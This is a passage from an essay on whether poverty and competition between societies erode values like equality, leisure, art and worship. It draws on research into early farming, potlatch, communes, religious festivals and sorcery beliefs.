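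The gap may have been even wider for the first farmers, who had no metal tools and much poorer crops. The foragers they displaced also had better land than foragers do now. But five populations is a small sample, and their returns varied widely. Kraft and colleagues found the opposite, with cultivators getting about three times as many calories per hour as foragers. Some of the disagreement may come from the crops, since cereals take far more preparation than crops such as plantains. The first farmers of the Near East grew wheat and barley, so Bowles's comparison suits them better.

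If farming yielded so little food for the work, why did anyone start? Suppose a forager gets 3,000 kilocalories from each of her best hours and 500 from each of her worst, while an hour of planting yields 1,000. She gains by planting instead of foraging during her worst hours, but each further hour of planting replaces a better hour of foraging. This explains why many foragers kept small gardens, but not why whole villages came to live on grain.

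Bowles suggests that farming was worth the effort in a few unusual places, and that the groups who took it up there then outgrew or overran their neighbours. Farmers moved around less than foragers, so small children were less of a burden and women could have more of them. Farmers also had grain and livestock that others wanted to steal, which gave them a reason to arm themselves, and they had enough people to use those weapons against their neighbours. On this account, farming could spread even though it made people work harder for their food, as Assadi's argument requires.

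### Did bad weather make people farm?

The economists Gregory Dow and Clyde Reed give a different explanation in *Economic Prehistory*, the book that Bowles and Bogaard were reviewing. They argue that the Younger Dryas, a cold and dry period that ended about 11,700 years ago, made much of south-west Asia uninhabitable for foragers. People crowded into the few good sites left, where each additional forager found less food, until planting became worth the effort. On this view, a worse climate made people poorer, and farming was their sensible response.

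Bowles and Bogaard object that people should have spread out and gone back to foraging once the climate improved. Dow and Reed reply that by then farmers had become better at farming. But the farmers in Bowles's data had thousands of years more practice, and they still got less food per hour of work than foragers.

The dates don't fit well either. Archaeologists look for early fields by the seeds of weeds that grow in tilled soil, and Dow and Reed rely on such seeds from a single site, Abu Hureyra in Syria. More recent research, some of which Bogaard co-wrote, found that many of these weeds also grow among wild cereals in untilled soil. A stricter test suggests that yearly tillage began after about 8500 BC, more than a thousand years after the cold period ended. Bowles and Bogaard therefore favour an older theory that a warmer and more stable climate made farming practical.

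### The Batek rice field

Bowles and Bogaard also give values a role in their own explanation of how farming began. About fifty years ago, two men of the Batek, a forager people in Malaysia, planted some rice. The other Batek simply harvested it. Batek custom required anyone who obtained a large amount of food to share it, so the two men felt obliged to divide the crop among the whole group, and they gave up farming.

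Bowles and Bogaard think farming depended on households being able to keep what they grew, and developed alongside houses with private storerooms. If they are right, a people who insisted on sharing everything could not farm, and so were likely to lose their land to farmers. This is one of the clearest ways competition could have destroyed something foragers valued. Consistent with this, Ringen and colleagues found that peoples who store food are less likely to share it daily. But farmers did not stop being generous. They gave feasts, and many had heavy obligations to relatives.

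Competition between societies also existed before farming. Dow and Reed believe that early foragers had little reason to fight, but Bowles and Bogaard cite a study of 15 archaeological and 8 recent forager populations in which fighting between groups caused an average of about 14 per cent of deaths. Most of these populations were at least partly settled, so small mobile bands may have been less violent. Even so, some foragers evidently had dangerous neighbours long before farming, and they still made music and art.

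### Does each age get the values it needs?

In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, Ian Morris proposes the broadest theory of how farming changed values. He argues that the way people get their energy determines how they can organise themselves, which in turn determines which values succeed. More energy supports more people living closer together. They try out different ways of organising themselves, and societies whose values suit their circumstances outlast or absorb the others. The table follows the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) summary of the book. Its Gini coefficients range from 0, when everyone has equal wealth, to 1, when one person owns everything.

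| | Foragers | Farmers | Users of fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per person per day | Up to about 5,000 kcal | Up to about 30,000 kcal | Over 230,000 kcal in the West by the 1970s |
| Political hierarchy | People resist it | People regard it as natural | People reject it in principle |
| Wealth inequality (Gini) | About 0.25 | About 0.48 | 0.25–0.35 seems most sustainable |
| Violence | Acceptable in some disputes | Acceptable mainly when rulers use it | Rarely acceptable |
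| Men and women | Men usually lead, but sexual rules are fairly relaxed | Men have much more power, and female chastity matters greatly | People increasingly reject inequality |

Foragers had equality partly because they enforced it, not only because they owned too little to fight over. When someone among the Ju/'hoansi tried to give orders, the others mocked, criticised or shunned him. People who put this much effort into preventing hierarchy presumably cared about equality, and most of the world's farmers ended up without it. By the definition of value erosion, the loss of equality is a better candidate than any loss of art or leisure.

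But the loss was far too slow for farming alone to explain it. Bowles and Bogaard report that the first states appeared on average 4,800 years after the first farming in the same region, and chiefdoms about 3,100 years after it. Morris accepts that there is little sign of entrenched inequality in the Near East before about 5500 BC. Scarce land and large draught animals seem to have mattered more than the adoption of farming. Morris reports that wealth gaps widened fastest where land had become scarcer than labour, and grew wider in Europe and Asia, where farmers had such animals, than in the Americas.

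Farming tools may have mattered for the position of women too. The economists Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn found that descendants of peoples who farmed with ploughs, which favour upper-body strength, have less equal attitudes to women today than descendants of peoples who used hoes. This supports Morris's general idea that technology shapes values, but it also means that "farming values" varied widely.

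Morris compares only attitudes to hierarchy and violence. He suspects that other values would show a similar pattern, and says that critics could test his theory by checking whether they do. Leisure and worship don't obviously fit. Kraft and colleagues found no clear difference in hours of work between foragers and people who cultivated small plots, although the Agta lost leisure as they turned to farm work. Medieval farmers had dozens of holy days a year.

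### Replies to Morris

The book includes replies by four critics. The classicist Richard Seaford objected that classical Athens, a farming society with a democracy, contradicts Morris's model rather than being an exception to it. Morris can reply that Athens still had plenty of hierarchy, since its democracy excluded women and slaves. Seaford also accused Morris of assuming that competition and efficiency drive all cultural change, as if the whole past had been a capitalist economy. Jonathan Spence, a historian of China, found Morris's picture bland because it gives no sense of what living in these societies was like.

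In a review titled *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, Pitetti (2017) sides with both critics. Morris answers that all scholarship simplifies, so the only question is how much simplification a problem needs. This is a fair defence of a theory about hierarchy. Spence's complaint is more serious for value erosion, because two peasant villages could have identical landlords and the same Gini coefficient while only one spent its winter evenings singing.

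The philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguished between the values a society holds and what is worth valuing. Her reply raises the question of whether peasants believed in hierarchy or put up with it. The novelist Margaret Atwood considered what might happen to values if civilisation collapsed.

One of Morris's own stories shows how hard it is to answer Korsgaard's question. As a graduate student he went to Kenya with a companion, both determined not to live like colonial anthropologists with underpaid servants. They found they couldn't look after themselves, so they hired local women to fetch water and cook. Morris takes this to show that his values had adapted to life in a farming society. But he may have hired the women only because he needed the help, without any change in his values. People can live by the rules of a hierarchy for years without coming to value it, and archaeologists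 can't easily tell whether they did.

### Gods, shame and self-control

Hanson, who described the em scenario, has drawn a similar contrast in blog posts from 2010 onwards, collected by Arjun Panickssery as *Our Past*. In Hanson's account, foragers moved often, shared food, settled matters by talking, and spent a lot of time on music, dance and stories. Farmers worked longer at duller tasks, stayed in one place, obeyed their superiors, made better soldiers and cared more about honour and politeness.

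Much of this felt unnatural to foragers. Hanson thinks they did it partly because they came to believe in powerful gods who would punish wrongdoers. Farming communities were also larger and denser, which made the threat of being shunned for breaking a rule more effective. Both methods rely on fear, and he expects them to work best on poor people, who are often at risk of dying. As people grow richer, they become less afraid and gradually return to forager ways.

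If this is right, competition between societies would have strengthened worship, because fear of the gods made people work and obey. It would have reduced play, which had no such use.

The evidence for the mechanism is weak. Hanson cites psychological experiments in which reminders of death make people defend their culture's norms, but a large replication project, Many Labs 4, repeated a well-known experiment of this kind and found no effect. Most of the clear evidence for gods who punish immorality comes from societies with writing, which appeared thousands of years after the first farms. Earlier farmers may have believed in such gods too, but nobody can show that they did.

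*Staying Like Foragers* (Hanson, Overcoming Bias, 2026) tested whether the West has drifted back to forager ways. Hanson asked three language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West for each of four periods and to classify each change as a move towards forager or farmer habits. Of the changes they could classify, 37 per cent went towards forager habits between 1400 and 1726. The share rose to 59, 65 and 89 per cent in the next three centuries. The result depends on which changes the models listed, and their training data may well have included Hanson's posts, so it is at best suggestive.

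If people do go back to forager habits once they are rich enough, though, that would be encouraging for anyone worried about selection. It would mean that ten thousand years of farming, or about 400 generations, changed how people behaved much more than what they wanted. The old preferences would have stayed dormant all that time, as an interest in jokes and books did for six months in the starving volunteers in Minnesota.

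Caplan doubts that people changed much. In his Econlib review of Hanson's book, he says Shakespeare's characters seem at least as believable to him as modern ones, and he finds ancient Roman historians easier to understand than today's. He also rejects Hanson's link between wealth and liberal attitudes, because rich people tend to be more liberal about social matters but more conservative about economic ones. Shakespeare and the Romans lived in farming societies, so their writing can't show what changed when foragers became farmers. But it does suggest that jealousy, ambition and grief felt much the same in societies with slaves and kings as they do now.

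### Same livelihood, different rules

David Graeber and David Wengrow's *The Dawn of Everything* (2021) disputes the idea that a society's livelihood determines its values at all. For example, the Cheyenne and Lakota of the Great Plains lived for most of the year in small bands without powerful chiefs. During the autumn bison hunts they appointed leaders with a police force, which could whip people who disobeyed, destroy their property and kill those who resisted. After the hunt, everyone dispersed and the police lost their power. Graeber and Wengrow conclude that people knew several ways of organising a society and moved between them deliberately.

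In *Stop Making Sense*, his answer to the book, Morris says that this fits his theory. Hunting bison together takes more coordination than gathering food in small groups, so people had leaders when leaders were useful. The Shoshone likewise had leaders for rabbit drives. He is probably right about why the police appeared, but the example still counts against a simple version of value erosion. The Cheyenne accepted harsh discipline for several weeks each year because they needed the meat, but they still disliked being ordered about.

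Graeber and Wengrow also describe early cities with little sign of kings or a rich elite, including huge settlements in Ukraine and the cities of the Indus valley. Morris replies that these were only a few cases, and that most ancient cities did have rich and powerful rulers. He complains that Graeber and Wengrow never say how many exceptions would refute the general pattern. The complaint is reasonable, but Morris is not much clearer about how many exceptions like Athens would refute his own theory.

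The two sides are closer on family life. In their earlier essay *How to change the course of human history*, Graeber and Wengrow say that egalitarian cities were quite common but egalitarian households were not. They suspect that the most painful losses of freedom began at home, between men and women and between the old and the young.

### Fewer holy days

Competition might affect more than hierarchy. It might also make societies cut back on time and goods that don't add to output, and holy days were an obvious target.

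In 1536 the English church, by then under Henry VIII, abolished most of the holy days that fell during the harvest or while the law courts were sitting, keeping a few such as the feasts of the apostles. The reasons given in the order were that holidays encouraged idleness and that crops spoiled while people stayed away from the fields in good weather. An act of 1552 left 27 holy days besides Sundays, about half as many as on the medieval list from Hereford.

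People noticed the loss. In October 1536 the parishioners of Kirkby Stephen, in north-west England, rioted because their priest had not announced St Luke's Day. Their protest became part of the Pilgrimage of Grace, the largest rebellion of Henry's reign. The rebels had many other grievances, including the closure of monasteries, but the riot is good evidence that some parishioners wanted to keep the saint's day.

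Competition between societies was less clearly responsible. The order was about idleness and lost harvests at home, and Protestants objected to the worship of saints in any case. Pope Urban VIII's reduction of 1642 is an even weaker example. It made it harder for bishops to add new feasts, but it officially left Catholics with as many days off as they had four centuries earlier.

Rivalry between states played a larger part in the eighteenth century. Officials in Catholic countries complained that their Protestant neighbours worked more days and were richer for it. In the 1740s Prussia took Silesia, one of the Habsburgs' richest provinces, from Maria Theresa of Austria, who then needed more revenue for her army. During her reign, popes abolished the feasts that Austrian peasants went on keeping as their own. This resembles Bostrom's worry that a power might give up some of its pleasures before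 a rival forces it to. The peasants had no reason to care about the competition with Prussia, though it gave their ruler good reason to want more work from them.

### From churches to palaces

The Reformation also freed an enormous amount of wealth that had gone to religion. In *Religious Competition and Reallocation*, Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman (2018) describe how princes in the German-speaking lands gained from this. Before 1517, the Catholic Church had no serious competitor there, and it gave rulers legitimacy in exchange for land, tax exemptions and political influence. Protestant reformers needed the protection of princes and would support them in exchange for much less, so princes could close monasteries and take their property.

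Cantoni and colleagues collected records of new buildings in more than 2,000 towns and of the careers of university graduates. They report in the working paper that building shifted from churches to secular projects after 1517. Graduates of Protestant universities became less likely to work for the church and more likely to become administrators, and students turned from theology to law and the arts. All these changes were stronger in Protestant areas, although the territories that became Protestant and those that did not had followed similar trends before the Reformation.

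The kinds of secular building that grew most were palaces and administrative offices. The palaces included hunting lodges, which, like altars, added little or nothing to output. Cantoni and colleagues found no shift towards military building before 1600. Someone who believes in value erosion might have expected the savings to go into mills, workshops or armies instead.

These figures count construction projects, not the amount spent on each, and they would miss any money a prince spent on soldiers without building barracks. Many Germans still cared enough about religion to fight over how to worship, so the figures shouldn't be read as a loss of interest in God. Control over the money had passed from abbots to princes, who liked to build palaces.

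### Competing by giving things away

Some competition makes people put more of their wealth into display. The best-known case is the potlatch of the Kwakiutl, who now call themselves the Kwakwaka'wakw and traditionally lived by fishing on and around northern Vancouver Island. When a chief claimed a name or an inheritance, he invited other groups to a feast with dances and gave them blankets, canoes and food for witnessing his claim. Important guests had to give feasts in return, and a chief who gave less than his rival lost standing. Some chiefs burned fish oil or broke valuable sheets of copper to show how wealthy they were.

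Rivalry of this kind can escalate quickly. If each chief had to give a fifth more than his rival last gave, gifts would double after four rounds and be about 95 times as large after 25. Gifts can't grow for long unless people have more to give.

The Kwakiutl had more to give in the nineteenth century. The anthropologist Helen Codere, in *Fighting with Property* (1950), described how the number of blankets given away at a potlatch grew from a few hundred to many thousands after the Hudson's Bay Company opened a trading post among them in 1849. They earned money from furs and later from canneries, and factories had made blankets cheap. Over the same period, disease killed most of the population and left many noble titles without an obvious heir, so people who could never have claimed a title before competed for them with gifts. Colonial authorities also suppressed warfare, and some Kwakiutl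 said that they now fought with property instead of weapons.

The people who held the giant potlatches were falling in number and had more and more goods per head. They were not held at subsistence, so their potlatches don't show how much poor people can give away. But smaller potlatches were customary before the trading post opened, and the case shows that the effect of competition on a practice depends on how people win. Where they win by taking land, a group that puts its resources into feasts may have too few warriors, but where they win followers and rank by being generous, a chief who saves his blankets loses out to rivals who give theirs away.

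Canada, a far more powerful society, tried for almost seventy years to make the Kwakiutl more thrifty, and failed. It banned the potlatch in 1884 because missionaries and officials thought it wasteful and wanted the Kwakiutl to save their money and work steadily. The Kwakiutl went on holding potlatches in secret. After a particularly large one in 1921, the authorities sent about twenty people to prison and confiscated masks and coppers. Parliament dropped the ban in 1951, and families hold potlatches today.

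Graeber and Wengrow contrast the Northwest Coast with northern California, where the Yurok and their neighbours also fished for salmon. Nobles on the Northwest Coast owned slaves and gave away fortunes, while the Yurok admired hard work, thrift and private wealth. Graeber and Wengrow think the two regions developed partly by rejecting each other's habits. Others think the difference came from food, because dried salmon is ready to eat and so worth stealing, whereas acorns, the Californians' other staple, need hours of preparation. Whatever the reason, both ways of life were flourishing when Europeans arrived. If thrift gave groups a large advantage, we would expect the Yurok's habits to have spread up the coast.

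### Lost, replaced or redirected?

The first farmers don't look more austere than the foragers they displaced, though they should have been if competition between groups erodes values. Morris points out that foragers in England left a row of great posts near the site of Stonehenge, while the farmers who replaced them built burial mounds and large earthwork enclosures across the country. There were more farmers than foragers, so we can't tell whether the average farmer spent more time on monuments, but farmers didn't displace foragers by giving monuments up.

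Many foragers worked hard to keep their equality, but after several thousand years of farming most people had lost it. Some of the values that replaced it, such as obedience, were useful to groups at war, but many were useful mainly to landlords and husbands. The people who lost the most had the least say in the change, and few of them left any record of what they thought.

In the other cases, when some people's values lost ground, other people's usually gained. German monks lost their monasteries, and princes got palaces. Kwakiutl chiefs turned from raiding to giving but still wanted to outdo each other. The loss of English holy days comes closer to a plain loss, because the extra working days mostly benefited employers. A labourer in Kirkby Stephen who missed St Luke's Day got nothing in return that he wanted more than the holiday.

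## Did art and ritual survive because they were useful?

The farmers who displaced foragers kept building monuments, and most peoples in the historical record sang, feasted and prayed. This seems to count against the claim that poverty and competition strip away whatever people value for its own sake. But these practices may have lasted because they helped people find partners, trust one another or get help in bad years. If so, the record shows only that useful practices survive, which nobody disputes, and we can't infer from it what happens to music or worship once they stop being useful.

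Bostrom's scenario starts from his view that people enjoy art and games because the taste for them used to be adaptive. Hanson implies the same in *This is the Dream Time*, arguing that poor people mostly behaved adaptively and that only wealth lets people get away with doing otherwise. In a post on Overcoming Bias fifteen years later, he stood by this comparison but added that he had not thought enough about how painful a return to adaptive behaviour might be. On this view, poverty would have tended to weed out folk singing in 1300 if it had not been adaptive, but modern symphonies have not faced that pressure.

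The argument that art and ritual survived because they were useful can easily become circular. If our only evidence that a practice was useful is that it survived, no amount of surviving art could count against value erosion. We need separate evidence of what people gained from the practice.

### How much use is enough?

Festivals could have survived even if their benefits were very small. If population responded to income as weakly as it did in England, families that skipped festivals would have grown at most about 0.1 per cent a year faster than families that kept them, or 2.5 per cent per generation. If the families that kept festivals raised an average of two children to adulthood, those that skipped them would have raised at most about 2.05. Festivals would have made up this difference if they led to one extra surviving child for every twenty families, perhaps because a few young people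 met a husband or wife there, or because a guest later lent the family grain.

No study could reliably detect a benefit that small, because families differ in so many other ways. So a practice that looks like pure waste may have a net benefit or may really be waste, and we couldn't tell which. Researchers have had to look for much larger effects, mostly in courtship, cooperation and insurance.

### Music and courtship

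Charles Darwin suggested that music began as a way to attract mates. Miller, in *Precis of 'The mating mind'*, extends the idea to art, language and morality, which he thinks evolved in both sexes to advertise intelligence, creativity and good character. Singing or carving well takes coordination, memory and long practice, so a sickly or slow-witted person can't easily fake either skill. People who prefer skilled partners have more capable children, so both the skill and the preference spread.

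If Miller is right, selection within a population could favour art even though it takes time. A family that gave up music to dig for longer would have more food, but its children would be less attractive as mates.

The evidence is mixed. *Darwin's sexual selection hypothesis revisited*, a 2022 experiment, found that musicality made both men and women more sexually attractive. But attraction in an experiment may not lead to more partners or children. *How music-induced emotions affect sexual attraction* reports that in a study of over 10,000 Swedish twins, the more musical ones had less mating success. *How being perceived to be an artist boosts feelings of attraction* describes what appears to be the same study as finding no significant relation. Neither result gives Miller's theory much support, but most of the measures came from surveys not designed to test it, and mating success in modern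 Sweden may have little to do with mating success in an ice-age band.

Traditions of Conflict's *Sexual Selection Through Mate Choice Does Not Explain the Evolution of Art* opens with Darwin conceding that women in many societies couldn't choose their husbands freely, and that even those who could paid a lot of attention to a man's wealth and position. Where parents arrange marriages, playing the flute well helps a man marry only if it impresses the woman's father. Courtship also can't explain all music. Northern Aché women sang alone about dead relatives, which seems unlikely to have attracted husbands.

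### Why demanding communes lasted longer

Religious ritual may help people cooperate by showing who can be trusted. Nineteenth-century American communes are a good test of this because their members shared the work and the harvest. A lazy member ate as well as a hard-working one, so a commune needed to keep out people who only wanted to live off the others. Anyone could claim to be devoted, but people who didn't mean it were less likely to fast, give up alcohol and pray for hours every day.

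Hours of prayer that produce nothing can still help a commune by keeping out people who wouldn't do their share of the work. Suppose membership is worth 100 days of labour a year, and the rituals are as much of a burden as 40 extra days of work to a believer and 120 to a sceptic. The believer gains 60 days by joining, while the sceptic would lose 20 and so stays away. If the commune halves its rituals to save time, the burden falls to 20 days for the believer and 60 for the sceptic. The sceptic now gains 40 days by joining, and the commune fills up with people who don't do their share.

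The anthropologist Richard Sosis compared the histories of 200 communes. After twenty years, 39 per cent of the religious ones still existed, compared with 6 per cent of the secular ones. If the risk of closing was the same every year, about 5 per cent of the remaining religious communes and 13 per cent of the remaining secular ones closed each year. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, then recorded the rituals and restrictions that 83 of these communes imposed. The religious communes that demanded more of their members lasted longer, but extra demands made no difference to how long secular communes lasted.

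The result for religious communes has other possible explanations. A commune that lasts for eighty years has more time to invent rules than one that fails after three. It also leaves more letters and records, so historians know about more of its rules.

*Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2019) followed 454 newer American communes from 1995 and found that religion had no significant direct effect on which ones survived, once other differences were taken into account. Survival depended on how many members a commune had, whether it owned its land and how long it had already lasted. But part of religion's effect may work through these factors. If faith had helped a commune reach the age of fifty, for example, a comparison with other fifty-year-old communes would miss that. The study also tested whether a commune was religious, rather than how much it demanded of its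 members.

The secular communes in Sosis and Bressler's study also asked their members to make sacrifices, but apparently gained nothing by it. This would make sense if a sacrifice binds people together only when they regard it as sacred. In *Why aren't we all hutterites?*, Sosis asks how people bring themselves to accept the short-term burdens of a ritual for a benefit that comes much later. In the invented commune, the believer can do it because she minds the prayers less than the sceptic does. If the benefits of membership became her only reason to pray, she would be a sceptic too.

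Henrich links displays that involve pain or loss, such as firewalking, ritual scarring and animal sacrifice, to deep commitment and cooperation within a group. He theorizes that such displays also persuade onlookers. Children who see adults suffer for a god conclude that the adults really believe in him, and come to believe too. So a ritual can spread because it involves pain or loss, the opposite of what happens on Alexander's island of rats. But a ritual that benefited no one could spread just as well this way.

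### Koran study as insurance

Many Indonesians worshipped more when they became poor in the economic crisis of 1997 and 1998. If deprivation erodes values, they should have worshipped less. During the crisis, the rupiah fell from 2,400 to 16,000 per dollar, and food prices rose to more than two and a half times their earlier level. Chen (2008), in *Club Goods and Group Identity*, used a survey that followed 8,140 households before and after the crisis.

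Devout families differ from others in many ways, so Chen compared families that the crisis hit unequally for reasons that had little to do with religion. Families with wet rice fields gained from the higher price of rice, while civil servants' fixed salaries bought less and less. The harder a household was hit, the more likely it was to increase its communal Koran study. Each dollar per person per month that it had to cut from non-food spending made this about 2 per cent more likely. The average household cut $4.70 out of $7.34, which implies an increase of about 9 per cent. Hard-hit families were also more likely to move a child to an Islamic school, although these schools charged higher fees.

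More free time can't explain this, since the households in the most trouble worked slightly longer hours. They also didn't take part more in other social activities. Chen thinks they wanted insurance. In Chen's model, each household gives a share of its income to a common pool and receives help in proportion to that share, regardless of the amount. Suppose one household earns 100 and another earns 20, and each gives a tenth. The pool holds 12, and each receives 6. The richer household loses 4 to the poorer one and would be better off leaving, so the group needs some way to keep it in. Indonesians told Chen they attended partly because their neighbours would shame them if they didn't.

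The best evidence for this explanation is that hardship had about 80 per cent less effect on Koran study in places where people could get credit. Households that increased their Koran study also became 50 per cent less likely to need alms or credit three months later, compared with 20 per cent for those that cut back and 5 per cent for those that never took part. This comparison is weaker evidence, because many of the households that increased their study had been in unusual trouble and some would have recovered anyway. Chen's 2010 article also reports that religious institutions steadied spending most among people who had been less religious before the crisis.

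Insurance could explain why religion does well among the poor, but it would also leave religion vulnerable. If people came to Koran study only for help in hard times, they might stop coming once they could borrow from a bank. Chen's estimates explain why some households took part more than before, but they don't show that people left for this reason. By August 1998, 61 per cent of households were taking part.

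### Music as cheesecake

Music may never have been useful. The psychologist Steven Pinker calls it "auditory cheesecake". People like cheesecake because they evolved to like the fat and sugar in it. Pinker thinks music similarly pleases us because it stimulates abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as understanding speech and recognising emotion in a voice.

On this view, selection could not easily remove the love of music without damaging something people need. Planer and Sterelny (2024), in *The Agential View of Misfortune*, set out three conditions for such an explanation to work for a costly trait: the underlying ability evolved for a good reason, it normally produces the side effect, and no small change could remove the side effect while leaving the ability intact.

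Music may fail the last condition. Some people with normal hearing and speech get no pleasure from music, though they enjoy food and company as much as others do. Evolution could have produced a whole population like them if some of their indifference is genetic and if liking music had reduced survival or reproduction enough. Such people are rare, which suggests that liking music did very little harm or brought some benefit. Singing by the fire for an hour when nobody could hunt is consistent with very little harm.

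Liking music doesn't guarantee that people will keep making it in the same ways. The Northern Aché presumably have the same brains as their southern relatives, but they lost dancing and lullabies.

### Saints' days in the maize fields

Some practices have lasted for centuries at a measurable cost. Each town in Mexico has a patron saint, usually chosen when the Spanish conquered or founded the town, and holds a festival on that saint's day. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries these festivals typically lasted at least three days, and local governments in the Valley of Mexico spent three-quarters of their revenue on them. When the colonial government limited this spending in the 1790s, households took turns paying for the festivals.

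Montero and Yang (2022) report in *Religious Festivals and Economic Development* that the 28 men who sponsored festivals in the village of Santiago Yaitepec in 1973 spent an average of about $2,200 each in 2020 money. About half of the spending went on food, as in one version of the earlier Malthusian example, and that food could have fed the whole village for 13.5 days. Another fifth went on mescal, nearly a quarter on a new church, and the rest on things like fireworks and incense. In some places villagers had to sell land to pay for a festival.

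Montero and Yang studied whether the timing of a festival affected a town's economy. They used the date the Vatican sets for each saint, and estimated from climate and soil when each municipality should plant and harvest maize. In the part of Mexico they studied, nearly 12 per cent of municipalities had a festival in the month before planting or the month after the harvest began. People in these places had little time for the festival, or spent money on it that they could have used for seed and fertiliser. Their descendants' household incomes are now about 20 per cent lower than those in other municipalities.

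The towns don't seem to have avoided bad dates. Montero and Yang found no tendency to keep festivals away from planting and harvest, after allowing for the fact that many towns share a few popular saints, whose days fall in particular weeks. This clustering may explain why only 12 per cent of festivals fell in those two months, when about 17 per cent would have if saints' days were spread evenly through the year. Few towns later moved their festivals. Today 84 per cent of municipalities celebrate on the official date, and about half of the others celebrate within a week of it.

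Towns may have kept badly timed festivals partly because nobody noticed the cost. If a bad date slows growth by 0.1 per cent a year, after two hundred years the town is nearly 20 per cent poorer than it would otherwise have been, but no farmer could see the difference in a lifetime. Montero and Yang also found that people in these towns are more religious. A festival in the middle of the harvest is a more convincing sign of devotion than one in a slack month, and devout people are less willing to move a saint's day.

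The comparison shows that people can keep a harmful version of a custom for centuries when a less harmful one is available. It doesn't show that festivals are useless, because all the towns in it hold them. The Malthusian test is also less severe than the 20 per cent suggests. Montero and Yang think that before the twentieth century, lower yields would have made these towns smaller rather than poorer. And a town with a badly timed festival didn't risk losing its fields to the army of a neighbour with a better-timed one, because both were subjects of the same king.

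### Rainmakers and sorcerers

People also keep up rituals that can't do what they are meant to do. Suppose it rains in three weeks out of ten, whatever anybody does, and ten villages each hold a rainmaking ceremony. Three get rain. If people talk about every success but only a quarter of the failures, listeners hear of three successes and about two failures, so the ceremony seems to work more often than not. Planer and Sterelny point out that a clever rainmaker can improve the odds by working in the rainy season. A farmer facing ruin may reasonably try a ceremony that takes little effort, even if he doubts it will work.

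The belief that sorcerers cause misfortune is a much greater burden. In many small societies people blame illness, accidents and failed hunts on other people's secret magic. The Azande of central Africa knew that snake venom kills, but they wanted to know why the snake was there when this particular man walked by. They answered such questions by giving poison to a chicken and watching whether it died. They also put off journeys or took long detours to avoid people who might bewitch them.

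The harm was far greater among the Gebusi of Papua New Guinea. According to the anthropologist Bruce Knauft, about a third of adult deaths among them in the 1970s were violent, and more than half of these followed accusations of sorcery. If he is right, belief in sorcery led to the killing of more than one adult in six.

Planer and Sterelny can't find a benefit large enough to explain belief in sorcery. Religion may help people trust one another, but fear of sorcerers next door reduces trust. Good behaviour doesn't protect people either, because a sorcerer may attack out of envy or hit the wrong person. In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett argue that some false beliefs are useful in themselves, but their examples are positive illusions, unlike the belief that one's neighbours are plotting murder.

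The people who clearly gain are the specialists who detect sorcery. In one Gebusi case, a man died in the forest, probably by accident, and suspicion would normally have fallen on his wife. A specialist went into a trance, inspected the scene and blamed outsiders. The wife later had sex with the specialist. Planer and Sterelny suggest that specialists may first have earned trust as healers, and that over the generations their teachings shifted towards what suited them. Planer and Sterelny admit they can't fully explain why everyone else tolerated this.

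In *Sick Societies* (1992), the anthropologist Robert Edgerton collected many other harmful customs, because he thought his colleagues too readily assumed that every old custom served a purpose. Among the Marind-anim of southern New Guinea, for example, groups of men had ritual sex with a bride because they believed that semen made women fertile. The practice probably made many women infertile instead, and the Marind-anim raised children they had captured from their neighbours.

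If selection failed to remove customs as damaging as these, it may also have been too weak to remove a few evenings of singing. But a family can give up singing on its own and save the time, whereas a Gebusi who stopped believing in sorcerers could still be killed as one, and doubting might make him look guilty. Selection between groups could also do little to remove belief in sorcerers, because almost all of the Gebusi's rivals probably held similar beliefs. Planer and Sterelny cite a survey of small societies that identified only two without them.

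These customs are also weak evidence about what people value for its own sake. Villagers hold a rain ceremony because they want rain, and people don't enjoy fearing sorcerers. But people often sing and dance at such rituals, and they may have enjoyed that whether or not it rained.

### Are the costs as large as they look?

Scholars who think most religion is useful have several replies to such cases, and *On the origins of enchantment* (Seabright 2019) lists three. Some practices are less of a burden than they seem, some are given in exchange for valuable services, and some are signals that help believers find trustworthy partners. Seabright mainly defends the first reply. A false belief does little harm if no better one is available or if nothing important depends on it. Before modern science, for example, it was not foolish to think that the spirit leaves the body in dreams, because nobody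 had a better theory to act on.

The Mexican festivals fit these replies quite well. Sponsors gained prestige, their poorer neighbours got a good meal, and the badly timed festivals may have been especially good signals. Towns with badly timed festivals have lower incomes but also less inequality, and Montero and Yang say it is unclear whether people there are worse off overall.

Belief in sorcery is harder to explain this way. Seabright argues that very harmful beliefs appear almost entirely in farming and later societies with a large surplus. This would support Hanson, because it would mean people had to be rich enough to survive their worst mistakes. But the Gebusi, who lived from small gardens and wild food, believed in sorcery. Australian foragers had similar beliefs and often felt bound to avenge deaths they blamed on sorcery.

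Planer and Sterelny consider other replies. One is that belief in sorcery may do most people little harm most of the time, so they have no strong reason to resist it. The Gebusi death rate makes this hard to accept in their case, though they may be an extreme one. The psychologist Pascal Boyer suggests that the belief gives people an excuse not to help the sick, who can be blamed for bringing the attack on themselves. Planer and Sterelny answer that people often don't blame the victims of sorcery, and that they look for a sorcerer even after a death, when there is nobody left to help.

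### The societies that disappeared

Anthropologists can only study societies that lasted long enough for someone to describe them, which makes customs look safer than they were. Imagine 100 societies, half of which spend 15 per cent of their output on festivals and half 5 per cent. Over a thousand years, 40 of the lavish societies and 20 of the modest ones collapse or lose their land. Four-fifths of the lavish societies have gone, and average spending has fallen from 10 per cent to 7.5. But all 40 survivors have festivals, so a visitor might conclude that festivals do no harm, or even that a society needs them.

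All the surviving societies have festivals, but so did all the societies that collapsed, so the visitor might also be wrong to conclude that festivals were useful. To find out whether festivals help, we need to know about the failures. The communes are valuable evidence because many of them failed within living memory of their founding, and historians can still compare their rules with those of the communes that lasted.

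Despite this bias, the record is still of some use as a test of value erosion. If competition between groups favours austerity, the surviving societies should be the most austere, so art and festivals among them are evidence against the claim that nothing but work can survive. Survivors are much weaker evidence about how much was lost. We can't calculate the average in the invented example without knowing what the vanished sixty spent, and we lack that information about the vanished societies of most of prehistory.

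The bias also affects the list of harmful customs. Some peoples must have tried customs so damaging that they soon gave them up or died out, and nobody recorded those customs. The harmful customs we know about are those a society could survive for at least a few generations.

### Why people sing

Even if every song was once useful, people need not have sung for that reason. Parents are capable of loving their children because, over millions of years, those who cared for their young left more descendants. But a mother who sits up all night with a sick child does it for the child's sake, without thinking about her descendants, and adoptive parents can love a child just as much.

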